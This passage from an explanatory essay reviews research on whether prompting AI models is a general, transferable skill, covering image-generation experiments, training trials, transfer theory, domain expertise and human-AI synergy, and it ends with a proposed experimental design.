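The percentages also exaggerate the difference between the tasks. The total gain was 0.19 standard deviations for copying and 0.57 for logos. Adapted prompts were therefore worth about 0.09 standard deviations in copying and 0.04 in logo design, while the stronger model was worth 0.10 and 0.53. Adaptation supplied a small share of the gain in logo design mainly because DALL-E 3 was so much better at logos whatever the prompt. (The comparison is rough, because the researchers scored logos from single images and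 copies from an average of ten.)

Still, it makes sense that detail would matter more in copying an image than in designing a logo. A person trying to match a photograph can see what each attempt is missing and add it to the next prompt. A logo brief leaves most choices open, so a longer description may produce a different logo but not a better one.

These experiments show that ordinary people adapt to a model within half an hour, without any training. Each participant worked on only one image or logo, so the experiments didn't test whether people carry what they learn to a new task. Someone who had learned to describe a particular office building to DALL-E 3 might have started the next picture no better than anyone else.

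### When a program rewrites the prompt

In the copying task, automatic rewriting removed 58% of DALL-E 3's advantage over DALL-E 2. In the logo task, scores were 3.2% higher with rewriting, but the confidence interval ran from a 5.6% loss to a 12.1% gain, so rewriting may have had no effect.

GPT-4 typically added detail or restructured the prompt. An invented detail is likely to be wrong when someone is copying a picture, because only the user knows what the target contains, but many invented details will do when someone just wants an attractive logo. Users also didn't see the rewriting, which would have made it harder for them to learn how their own words affected the picture.

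Unlike the prompt optimisers described earlier, GPT-4 couldn't test its revisions and could only guess what the user wanted.

### Whether better models make skill matter less

Jahani and colleagues also use a simple mathematical model to ask who gains most when technology improves. The quality of the output, Q, depends on the capacity of the AI model, θ, the user's skill, s, and the effort the user puts into the prompt, x:

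Q = 1 − e^(−θsx)

Quality starts at 0 and approaches 1 as effort increases, but each extra unit of effort adds less than the one before. If a unit of effort costs k, a sensible user chooses x to maximise Q − kx. They should stop when another unit of effort would add only as much quality as it costs:

θs × e^(−θsx) = k

Solving this for x gives the best amount of effort, and putting that into the first formula gives the quality it achieves:

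x* = ln(θs/k) / (θs)

Q* = 1 − k/(θs)

The gap in quality between a skilled user with skill s₁ and an unskilled user with skill s₂ is then:

gap = (k/θ) × (1/s₂ − 1/s₁)

Since θ is in the denominator, doubling the capacity of the AI model halves the gap. For example, suppose k is 0.05, the skilled user has s = 0.8, the unskilled user has s = 0.4, and θ rises from 0.4 to 0.8:

| Situation | Skilled user | Unskilled user | Gap |
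|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, best effort | 84.4% | 68.8% | 15.6 points |
| New model, same effort as before | 97.6% | 90.2% | 7.3 points |
| New model, new best effort | 92.2% | 84.4% | 7.8 points |

With the new model, the unskilled user does exactly as well as the skilled user did with the old one. The gap between the two users mostly closes before either changes their behaviour, then widens slightly when both adjust their effort. The researchers prove that this pattern holds in general for their formula.

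The experiments support the main prediction. In the copying task, the upgrade to DALL-E 3 raised similarity by about 0.021 at the 10th percentile of results and about 0.012 at the 90th. In the logo task, the gain in strength was about 1.07 at the 10th percentile and 0.55 at the 90th. In both tasks, the stronger model accounted for most of the narrowing of the gap between weaker and stronger results. The effect of adapted prompts showed no reliable pattern. If anything, it was larger for the weaker results, whereas the formula predicts that adaptation widens the gap.

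These percentiles rank results rather than people, so a poor image could have come from an unskilled user or from a skilled user's failed experiment. The narrowing is consistent with the idea that skill matters less with a better model, but doesn't test it directly.

The formula explains the shrinking gap better than it explains why people wrote longer prompts for the stronger model. In the example above, the skilled user's best effort falls from 5.8 to 4.0 units, because the new model achieves so much that further effort isn't worthwhile. That is why both users score lower in the last row of the table than in the row above it. In the formula, a better model justifies more effort only while Q* is below 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. Jahani and colleagues assume that effort is only a small burden, which puts most users above that level. The formula then implies that people who adapt to a better model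 will try less hard and lose some of the gain, but the participants wrote more and did better. The researchers describe their formula as illustrative.

Evidence from text models is similar, although it compares prompts rather than people. *Impact of Prompt Engineering on the Performance of ChatGPT Variants* tested models on medical students' exams. On the midterm, a structured prompt raised GPT-3.5's score from 59.2% to 69.8% and GPT-4's from 81.4% to 84.6%. It made no significant difference to GPT-4o or o1, which already scored around 90%.

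All this applies to a fixed task with a maximum score. People often give better models harder work, as Boris Cherny advises, and skill again has plenty of room to make a difference there.

### What a model can produce and what people can get from it

A user may fail to get a particular picture because the model can't make it, or because the user can't get the model to make it. Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, separate these two causes:

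total shortfall = producibility gap + steerability gap

The producibility gap is the difference between the best imaginable output and the best one the model can make. The steerability gap is the difference between the best output the model can make and the one the user gets.

To measure steerability alone, the researchers had a model generate an image and then asked people to reproduce it with the same model, which ensured that the model could make it. They tested ten image models with 277 people and 554 goal images, allowed five attempts at each image, and had other people judge the results.

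The judges said they would be dissatisfied with 60% of the attempts. They found the fifth image closer to the goal than the first only 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Often the problem was the image model rather than the description. On the first attempt, judges thought 54% of the prompts matched the goal image better than the images generated from them did. By the fifth attempt, this had risen to 62%.

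People's best attempts were 23% closer to the goal than their first ones, by an automatic measure. But even if people don't improve, the best of five attempts will come after the first 80% of the time. To find out how much of the improvement came from having more attempts, Vafa and colleagues asked a language model for variations on each person's first prompt, without showing it the goal or the first result. With as many attempts as the person had, the model's variations achieved 52% of the human improvement, and with 20 attempts they achieved 87%.

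So roughly half of the apparent learning required no knowledge of the goal or the result. The other half presumably came from people looking at the pictures and correcting their prompts. That real but modest gain fits the small effect of adaptation in the DALL-E experiments, where participants had twice as many attempts and the researchers averaged out much of the luck by generating ten images from each prompt.

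Vafa and colleagues ran a smaller test with five language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each of 62 people saw a news headline and a version rewritten in a different style. They had to get a model to produce the rewritten version, but their prompts couldn't include any of the words the rewrite had added. Judges were very satisfied with only 17% of the results. The last attempt was better than the first about half the time, as expected by chance. The ban on those words makes the task harder than ordinary prompting, where people can write the phrase they want.

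In a further experiment with 500 people and an older image model, some participants wrote one prompt and then repeatedly chose between their current image and two suggested variations. When the researchers had trained the program to suggest useful variations, the final image was closer to the goal than the first one 74% of the time, compared with 55% for people who rewrote their prompts. As with refining an answer over several turns, the people choosing between images only had to recognise a better result. Such an interface could reduce the need for prompting skill without teaching anyone to prompt.

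### What training changes

Practice doesn't always help beginners. *What Should We Engineer in Prompts?* (Ma, Shen and colleagues, 2024) cites a 75-minute study in which novice programmers failed to improve at prompting even though they could see the generated code and the test cases. Ma and colleagues therefore designed a course, as did Tran and colleagues. *Prompt Coach* (Mehra, Singi and colleagues, 2026) presents an automatic tutor for professional developers. In *The Effect of Education in Prompt Engineering*, Bashardoust, Feng and colleagues gave science journalists a two-hour workshop.

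A control group shows how much people would have improved without the training. It also matters whether researchers scored the prompts or the results, because a prompt can look better without producing better results.

| Study | Participants | Control group | What the researchers scored | Change after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mehra and colleagues | 15 developers | None | Prompts | From 63.0 to 71.7 out of 100 |
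| Bashardoust and colleagues | 29 journalists | None | Finished posts | Better on one topic, worse on the other |
| Ma and colleagues | 30 novices | Standard prompting tutorial | Prompts and results | 20% gain, against 1% in the control group |
| Tran and colleagues | 55 engineering students | Lesson on reading code | Whether the code passed tests | 10.8-point gain, against 1.1 in the control group |

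#### Prompt Coach

Prompt Coach is a tutor that runs inside a code editor. It rates each prompt on eight qualities and asks questions about the weak ones, such as what a function should do if it receives an empty list. Fifteen developers wrote prompts for three tasks, spent an hour with the tutor, and then wrote prompts for three new tasks without it. Thirteen of them improved.

The developers' clarity scores stayed at about 80. The largest gains were in stating constraints (from 50.5 to 66.5) and planning for errors (from 52.6 to 68.7), so they had mainly learned to include more information.

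Mehra and colleagues didn't score any code, so it is unknown whether this produced better code. GPT-4.1 scored the prompts using the same set-up as the tutor's ratings, so the developers had spent an hour learning what scores well under that set-up. The researchers had also removed detail from the task descriptions, so the developers may have earned some marks for constraints they made up. Everyone did one set of three tasks before training and a second set afterwards, and the second set may simply have been easier to write prompts for.

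The correlation between years of programming experience and the score before training was only 0.11. Mehra and colleagues take this to suggest that prompting is a distinct skill. With only 15 people, however, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.43 to 0.59, so the true correlation could be fairly strong. All of the developers also had at least three years' experience, so there were no beginners to compare them with.

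*Not Everyone Wins with LLMs* (2025) looked at results and came to a different conclusion. Technical experience was the strongest predictor of how well students did on data science homework with AI. Experienced students gave clearer context and divided the work into parts, while novices tended to turn to the AI only when they ran into trouble. Demonstrations and extra time helped students write clearer prompts, but they still found it hard to evaluate the output. *Faculty-precepted AI-generated clinical cases in preclinical biochemistry* similarly reports, from interviews and other qualitative evidence, that students who knew more biochemistry wrote more precise prompts and were better at spotting errors.

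#### The journalists

The journalists used ChatGPT to turn the summary of a scientific article into a short social media post, once before the workshop and once after. Four experts scored the posts without knowing which came before the workshop and which came after, adding points for depth and subtracting them for errors.

The workshop changed how the journalists wrote prompts. The share who supplied context rose from 41% to 69%, and the share who refined their prompts rose from 55% to 72%. The number who gave examples stayed at one. The journalists' rating of their own expertise also rose, from 3.38 to 3.72 out of 7. But the posts didn't improve overall. The average score rose from −1.31 to −0.69 for posts about psychiatric hospitalisation and fell from 0.13 to −0.62 for posts about gun violence. Ratings by 285 ordinary readers were also mixed.

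Bashardoust and colleagues suggest that the training suited one topic better than the other, but a simpler explanation is that one group of journalists may have been better at the task. Half the journalists wrote about hospitalisation before the workshop and gun violence after it, and the other half did the reverse. One group scored −1.31 before and −0.62 after, and the other scored 0.13 before and −0.69 after. The second group scored higher on both topics, by 0.62 and 0.75 points. If that group was just better at the task, the training had almost no effect, since the average score across both groups was −0.59 before the workshop and −0.66 after it.

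This is a reason to be careful about judging learners by the techniques they use. The journalists' workshop used ChatGPT-3.5, so a newer model might have made better use of what the journalists had learned. *Use Me Wisely* (Ognibene, Donabauer and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models can detect recommended features in learners' prompts, and GPT-4 detected most of them well. That could make feedback much easier to give, but like the AI Fluency Index, it doesn't measure results.

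#### The randomised trials

The two studies with control groups are better evidence because they assigned people at random and also looked at results. Ma and colleagues taught novices to state requirements, meaning what the finished product should do. During training, a program pointed out requirements they had missed or got wrong, for instance by swapping the rows and columns of a game board. In the tests, people saw examples of a chatbot at work, such as a travel adviser, and had to write a prompt that would reproduce the chatbot.

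The control group did a standard prompting tutorial and hardly improved. Better requirements also correlated with better output. An automatic optimiser improved the novices' prompts but couldn't close the gap between the groups, presumably because it can't add requirements it hasn't been given. When the researchers replaced GPT-4o with the reasoning model o3-mini, the output followed the stated requirements more closely, so users still needed to state their requirements with a more capable model.

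This trial is the strongest evidence here that people can learn to write better prompts, but it had only 30 participants and tested exactly what one group had practised. Participants were also given the goal, whereas in ordinary work, deciding on the requirements may be harder than writing them down.

Tran and colleagues used a stricter test. Students saw pairs of inputs and outputs, such as a list of numbers before and after filtering, and had to work out the rule and describe it in a prompt. A program ran the code generated from the prompt against test cases. The 45-minute lesson taught students to state the input, the output and how to get from one to the other, and to add an example.

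The students who had this lesson improved by 9.7 percentage points more than the control group, which is less than one extra problem out of eight. The difference wasn't statistically significant, so the lesson may have helped a little or not at all. Their confidence in their prompting rose by 35.4 points, much more than their performance. Even in the control group, whose lesson didn't cover prompting, confidence rose by 21.9 points while performance rose by 1.1, perhaps because taking the tests made prompting feel familiar.

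Tran and colleagues think prompting may need more time and practice. Their students attempted at most 19 problems, including both tests, while the small model that Singhal and colleagues trained to write prompts learned from 12,800 scored attempts. A single lesson can't show how much someone would learn from months of practice with reliable feedback.

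## What would count as a general prompting skill

Months of practice could make someone very good at getting database queries out of one model and no better at anything else. That would be a skill, but a narrow one. People who say that everyone should learn prompting usually mean something broader, which ought to pass these tests:

1. A skilled person gets better results than a plain request containing the same information.
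2. They can tell which of two prompts will do better before anyone runs them.
3. They succeed in an unfamiliar subject and on an unfamiliar model.
4. Their advantage remains over people who know just as much about the subject.
5. The people who do better on one occasion also do better on the next.
6. Training improves people's results more than a control group's.

Comparing a skilled person's prompt with a plain request is fairer if everyone gets the same folder of background material and the plain request consists of the whole folder plus a one-line instruction. The skilled person then has to do better by leaving things out, resolving contradictions or settling questions that the folder leaves open. If researchers instead copy every fact the skilled person thought to mention into the plain request, they remove most of the skill from the comparison and test only the wording, which made little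 difference to average scores in the codebook experiment.

The ability to predict which prompt will work better also needs a fair test. Suppose someone sees 40 pairs of prompts that differ only in wording and has to say which of each pair scored higher on a large evaluation set. A person who guesses will get 20 right on average, and 26 or more about 4% of the time. About four in 100 guessers would therefore look talented, so the high scorers should take the test again with new pairs. Failing the test wouldn't prove that someone has no prompting skill, because a person who is good at testing prompts can find the better one without predicting it.

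### How far learning carries

Psychologists have studied transfer, which is success on tasks other than the ones a person trained on, for more than a century. In *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function*, Thorndike and Woodworth (1901) had people practise marking every word that contained both e and s until they were much faster, and tested them on other words before and after. They concluded from experiments like this that practice at one task helps with another only where the two share identical elements, and that the benefit falls off quickly as the tasks become less alike.

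How well someone's prompting transfers between tasks should depend on whether they have mostly learned steps that the tasks share or facts about one subject. Asking a model for a tenancy agreement and asking it for a chemistry worksheet share steps such as saying who the result is for and checking it against the request, but knowing what makes a tenancy agreement valid doesn't help with the worksheet.

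Barnett and Ceci (2002), in *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, argued that research on far transfer had made little progress because people kept comparing unlike cases. Three of the nine dimensions they proposed concern what a person learned: how specific the skill is, what kind of improvement counts, and how much the person must remember without help. The other six concern how far the new situation is from the old one in subject, place, time, purpose, social setting and modality (writing or speech, for instance). A task can be near on one dimension and far on another, so they considered it misguided to estimate a single effect size for far transfer.

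For prompting, we need to add at least one more dimension, the model. Someone who moves from law to chemistry on the same model loses the use of different knowledge than someone who stays with law and changes models. The training trials and DALL-E experiments in the previous section provide little evidence about far transfer of either kind.

Remembering to use a skill can also be harder than using it. *Transfer*, a review written for biology teachers, calls transfer "notoriously difficult", partly because students often don't realise that what they know applies in a new context. A programmer who always decides how to test a function before writing it may never think of telling a travel planner what a good itinerary would look like. An experiment that reminds people to use what they learned would not detect this problem.

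### The case for domain knowledge

The main rival explanation is that good prompters know their subject. Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs reward expertise*, calls domain expertise the most important skill in prompting. His example is a conversation between ChatGPT and Terence Tao, a leading mathematician. It was about the Jacobian conjecture, a claim about when one polynomial function can be reversed by another, which Anthropic's model Fable had just helped to disprove.

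Tao's messages were short, and he responded to the gist of an answer instead of going through it point by point. When something looked wrong, he would remark, for example, that it was more complex than he had hoped, rather than contradict the model. He made leaps of his own and almost never followed the model's suggestions about what to do next. Tao also got more concise answers than Goedecke gets about mathematics, which Goedecke attributes to Tao signalling that he was an expert.

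A beginner could copy most of this style in a few minutes, but wouldn't know which part of an answer looked odd or what to ask next. Goedecke writes that he couldn't have got as far as Tao even with unlimited tokens. His explanation fits the earlier arithmetic about accepting bad answers, in which better judgement helped more than a much better prompt.

Still, this is a single conversation with an extraordinary person. According to OpenAI's *Terence Tao* (2026), Tao had also moved over the previous year or so from cautious experiments with AI to regular use. His success could therefore come from knowing mathematics, from general ability or from experience with chatbots. To separate these, we could observe an equally expert mathematician who had never used a chatbot, or Tao working on a subject he knows little about. Goedecke also admits that he couldn't have asked Tao's questions, which makes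 it hard for him to judge which of them mattered.

His remarks about his own job are less striking but make a better comparison, because the person stays the same and only the domain knowledge changes. When he knows a code base well, he can ask the model whether the program already does something, or whether the solution could be simpler. When he doesn't, he gets much less out of the same model. Goedecke didn't measure the difference, but an experiment could.

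### Specifying a task

In *Prompting Is Programming*, Brethorst (2026) qualifies his earlier argument that domain expertise is what matters. He had watched a friend, a liberal arts professor, make no progress with Claude. The professor never stated the goal. Each answer was reasonable given what Claude had been told, but slightly off, and each correction took the conversation in a different direction.

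Brethorst separates judging an answer from specifying the task. Knowing what a right answer looks like helps only once there is an answer worth judging. Programmers learn the habits needed to get one through years of correction by compilers, which translate code and reject it when it breaks the rules. Programmers decide what goes in and what should come out, divide the work into steps small enough to check, and think about awkward cases. When the result is wrong, they look for the fault in their own instructions, change one thing and try again.

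His example is a request to "put together a report on Q3 sales". He writes that an engineer would ask which file holds the data, how to break it down, what to compare it with, and what to do about the two regions that reorganised mid-quarter. But an engineer from outside the company wouldn't know about the reorganisation. The general habit is to ask whether anything unusual happened that quarter, and answering that question requires domain knowledge. Someone who has the habit but lacks the knowledge can ask a colleague, which the professor did not do.

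The evidence is again anecdotal, and the theory is hard to test as Brethorst states it. He says that the non-engineers who do well with AI almost always have "a programmer's brain", and mentions people who build elaborate spreadsheets or analyse data in the programming language R. If doing well with AI is enough to show that someone has a programmer's brain, no observation can count against the theory. A fair test would first measure how well people write precise instructions, then look at their results with a model.

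Existing studies don't settle the question either. *Not Everyone Wins with LLMs* finds a link between technical experience and results, but the task was data science homework, where technical experience is also domain knowledge. Ma and colleagues' trial of training people to state requirements is better support for Brethorst.

### Working with AI and working alone

If success with AI depended only on domain knowledge, the people who answer questions best on their own should also do best with AI. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2025) tested something close to this, using the results of 667 people who answered reasoning questions with and without help from GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B. The data probably come from *ChatBench*, which turned 396 questions from the MMLU exam into 7,336 conversations between people and two models.

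They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates people's abilities and the difficulty of questions together. In a simplified form, each person has one ability for working alone, θ, and another for working with AI, κ:

log-odds of a right answer alone = θ − difficulty

log-odds of a right answer with AI = κ − difficulty

Working with GPT-4o raised accuracy by 29 percentage points, and working with Llama raised it by 23. Treating θ and κ as separate abilities improved the statistical model's score for predicting new data by 50.9, about five times the standard error (Riedl and Rosas, 2026, *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*). So results with AI depended on something that solo results didn't capture.

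That something might still be partly domain knowledge. People can often recognise a right answer that they couldn't have produced, and a test taken alone measures only what they can produce. Abilities can also be separate but correlated. *Your Smartest Employees Might Be Your Worst AI Collaborators* (2025), a summary by a company that sells a tool for assessing such skills, says that solving problems well alone doesn't predict solving them well with AI. But Riedl and Weidmann report that high-ability users did best overall, although lower-ability users gained the most.

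The skill also seems to involve more than copying the model's answer. People improved even on questions that the AI alone got wrong, and those who gained most on these questions tended to gain most on the others too, with a correlation of 0.80 (interval 0.53 to 0.96). According to the company's summary, Llama alone scored 39% and people working with it scored 78%, which implies that people alone scored about 55%. If a person's mistakes and Llama's were independent, someone who always picked the better of the two answers would be right on 1 − 0.45 × 0.61, or about 73%, of the questions, which is still below 78%.

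Part of this has more ordinary explanations. A model that fails a question under a fixed test prompt may get it right when a user rephrases it, and a wrong answer can remind the user of something they already knew. Riedl and Rosas's definition of synergy includes such reminders, because the knowledge appears only when the person and the AI work together. A reminder improves the result but takes no skill at prompting.

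Riedl and Weidmann link the ability to work with AI to theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others know and believe. Theory of mind predicted how well people did with AI but not how well they did alone. According to the company's summary, the researchers looked for signs of it in users' messages, such as telling the model that the user was a beginner in physics or asking whether the model could be wrong. Users with little theory of mind wrote things like "answer this question" without saying which question.

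That last mistake leaves out information that no model could have made up for. The finding supports the idea that some people are better than others at noticing what the reader of a prompt lacks, which is also what Thorsten Ball tells people to think about. But the ratings came from the same conversations whose results they were meant to explain. A user who already understood the physics could, for that reason alone, ask more pointed questions, look better at perspective-taking and get more right answers.

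Riedl and Rosas add that access to AI gave no benefit when theory of mind was zero. Their estimate is −0.07, with an interval from −0.84 to 0.70. If these are log-odds, as is usual in this kind of model, the upper end would raise a 55% chance of a right answer to 71%, so a considerable benefit is still possible.

This is good evidence that people differ in how well they use a chatbot, even after accounting for how well they answer questions unaided, but it is weaker evidence of a general prompting skill. The questions were complete, so users hardly needed to specify a goal. Riedl and Rosas also treat the data as involving a single AI partner, so we can't tell whether someone worked well with AI in general or only with that model.

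### One practitioner in seven fields

In *Augment Engineering*, Calboreanu (2026) makes the boldest claim for a general skill, that someone who has mastered prompting and preparing context can apply both to any purpose-built AI tool in any field. His evidence is his own work between November 2025 and March 2026, when he used five AI tools in seven fields. He had a background in software and cybersecurity, and five of the fields were new to him. He estimates that he needed about two hours with a new tool to produce his first professional-quality presentation, about four to produce his first video, and about a week to produce a publishable draft of an academic paper.

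Nobody else attempted the same work, so there is no way to know how much his prompting skill helped. A beginner might make an acceptable training video in four hours, because the tool automates so much of it. Calboreanu says that in these fields "the domain knowledge was encoded in the tool". His theory predicts that he would learn each new tool faster than the last, but any improvement was not statistically significant. Clients who already worked with his company accepted the videos and presentations, but academic reviewers had accepted none of his six submitted papers by the end of the study.

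He also sorted 200 of his exchanges with Claude and ChatGPT into four levels of sophistication. He accepted the first answer 14.6% of the time at the lowest level and 44.4% at the highest, a statistically clear trend. But the levels differ in information as well as form. An example from the lowest level is "Write a summary of the meeting notes", with no files or constraints, while a third-level prompt includes at least two files, such as a requirements document and an earlier draft. His prompts also became more elaborate over the course of the study, while Anthropic released several better models. Better information, practice and better models could each explain the rise. He also classified all the exchanges himself.

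Calboreanu acknowledges most of these problems and asks for controlled comparisons with many practitioners. He also gives a reasonable explanation, based on Thorndike's theory, of why the skill should transfer: all these tools involve preparing structured input, checking the output against a standard and revising it. The case that didn't fit supports this. His prompting skills didn't help him automate his project-management system, which needed code instead of structured requests and took about a week of ordinary programming.

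### Which parts could transfer

Much of this disagreement is about different parts of the same activity:

| Part of prompting | In a new subject | On a new model |
|---|---|---|
| Specifying goals | The habit of setting a standard carries over, but the right standard may not | Carries over |
| Supplying context | The habit of asking what the reader lacks carries over, but the facts don't | Mostly carries over, though some models can find more for themselves |
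| Judging outputs | Only general checks carry over, such as running code or opening the references | Mostly carries over, though the typical mistakes change |
| Testing | The method carries over, but someone has to supply the right answers | The method carries over, but the results need checking again |
| Knowing a model's quirks | Partly carries over | Often doesn't carry over |

These expectations are based on shared elements, and researchers have tested few of them directly. The last row has the most evidence, from the uneven results of Singhal and colleagues' prompt writer on other models and from the Claude Code team's experience with new models. A person might still be quick at discovering an unfamiliar model's quirks, which would be a general skill even though the quirks are specific to that model.

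Testing probably transfers best, but it has little to do with language. Someone who has run drug trials already understands why a prompt that scores higher on twelve cases may not be better. Similarly, a good manager specifies the goal and supplies context when handing work to a new colleague. So if a general prompting skill exists, much of it may consist of skills that people had before language models.

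### An experiment that could decide

To separate these explanations, researchers need to vary the people, the subjects and the models in the same experiment. They could recruit lawyers and biologists, with experienced and inexperienced prompters in each profession, and test how much everyone knows about both subjects. Each person would then do legal and biological tasks on a model they know and one they don't. To make sure a model is unfamiliar to everyone, the researchers could train one to behave in unusual ways.

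Everyone would get the same folder of material for each task and no reminders about technique. The researchers would run each person's first prompt several times, alongside the plain request containing the whole folder. They would also keep the final result each person reached after 20 minutes of refinement. Specialists would mark the results without knowing who produced them. Participants would also rate some ready-made answers, which would measure their judgement separately from their prompting.

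Suppose a lawyer scores 80 on the legal tasks and 60 on the biological ones, and a biologist scores the reverse. Both average 70, so neither is the better prompter in general, and the subject explains the whole difference. If the lawyer scored 80 on both and the biologist 60 on both, the difference would be general. Real results will be a mixture, which a statistical model can divide up:

score = average + subject + model + person + (person × subject) + (person × model) + remainder

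The person term is how much better someone does across all subjects and models. The person × subject term is how much better they do in a particular subject, and the person × model term does the same for a particular model. Researchers can estimate how much each of these adds to the variance, V, in people's scores. The correlation between people's scores on two tasks that differ in both subject and model should then be:

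r = V(person) / [V(person) + V(person × subject) + V(person × model) + V(remainder)]

Suppose the four variances are 20, 50, 10 and 20. The correlation would be 0.2 when both the subject and the model change, 0.3 when only the subject changes, and 0.7 when only the model changes. Domain knowledge would then be the main explanation, though there would also be a modest general skill.

Experienced prompters may simply be more able or more interested people, so the experiment also needs random assignment to training. Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human-AI synergy*, call for research on human-AI interaction that explicitly tests how people learn. Half the participants could practise for ten weeks with reliable feedback on their results while the others spent as long on something else. Both groups would then face a new subject and a new model.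 The main explanations predict different results:

| Result | General skill | Domain knowledge | Knowledge of one model | Superstition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced prompters beat equally knowledgeable beginners on a familiar model | Yes | Hardly | Yes | No |
| They still do so on an unfamiliar model | Yes | Hardly | No | No |
| The same people do best when the subject changes | Yes | No | Only on the same model | No |
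| Trained people beat the control group on a new subject and model | Yes | No | No | No |

The trial would have to be large. An 80% chance of detecting a true difference between two groups requires about 2 × 7.85 × (SD / difference)² people per group, where SD is the standard deviation of their scores. If the SD is 15 points, detecting a 5-point benefit from training takes about 141 people per group. A trial of 30 people, with 15 per group, could reliably detect only a benefit of at least about 15 points.

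To test whether a general skill is specific to AI, the researchers could also give some of the same requests to human specialists and mark their work the same way. If the people who get the best results from models also get the best results from the specialists, the skill is mostly giving clear instructions. If some people do well only with models, including unfamiliar ones, they have learned something about language models that a good manager wouldn't already know.
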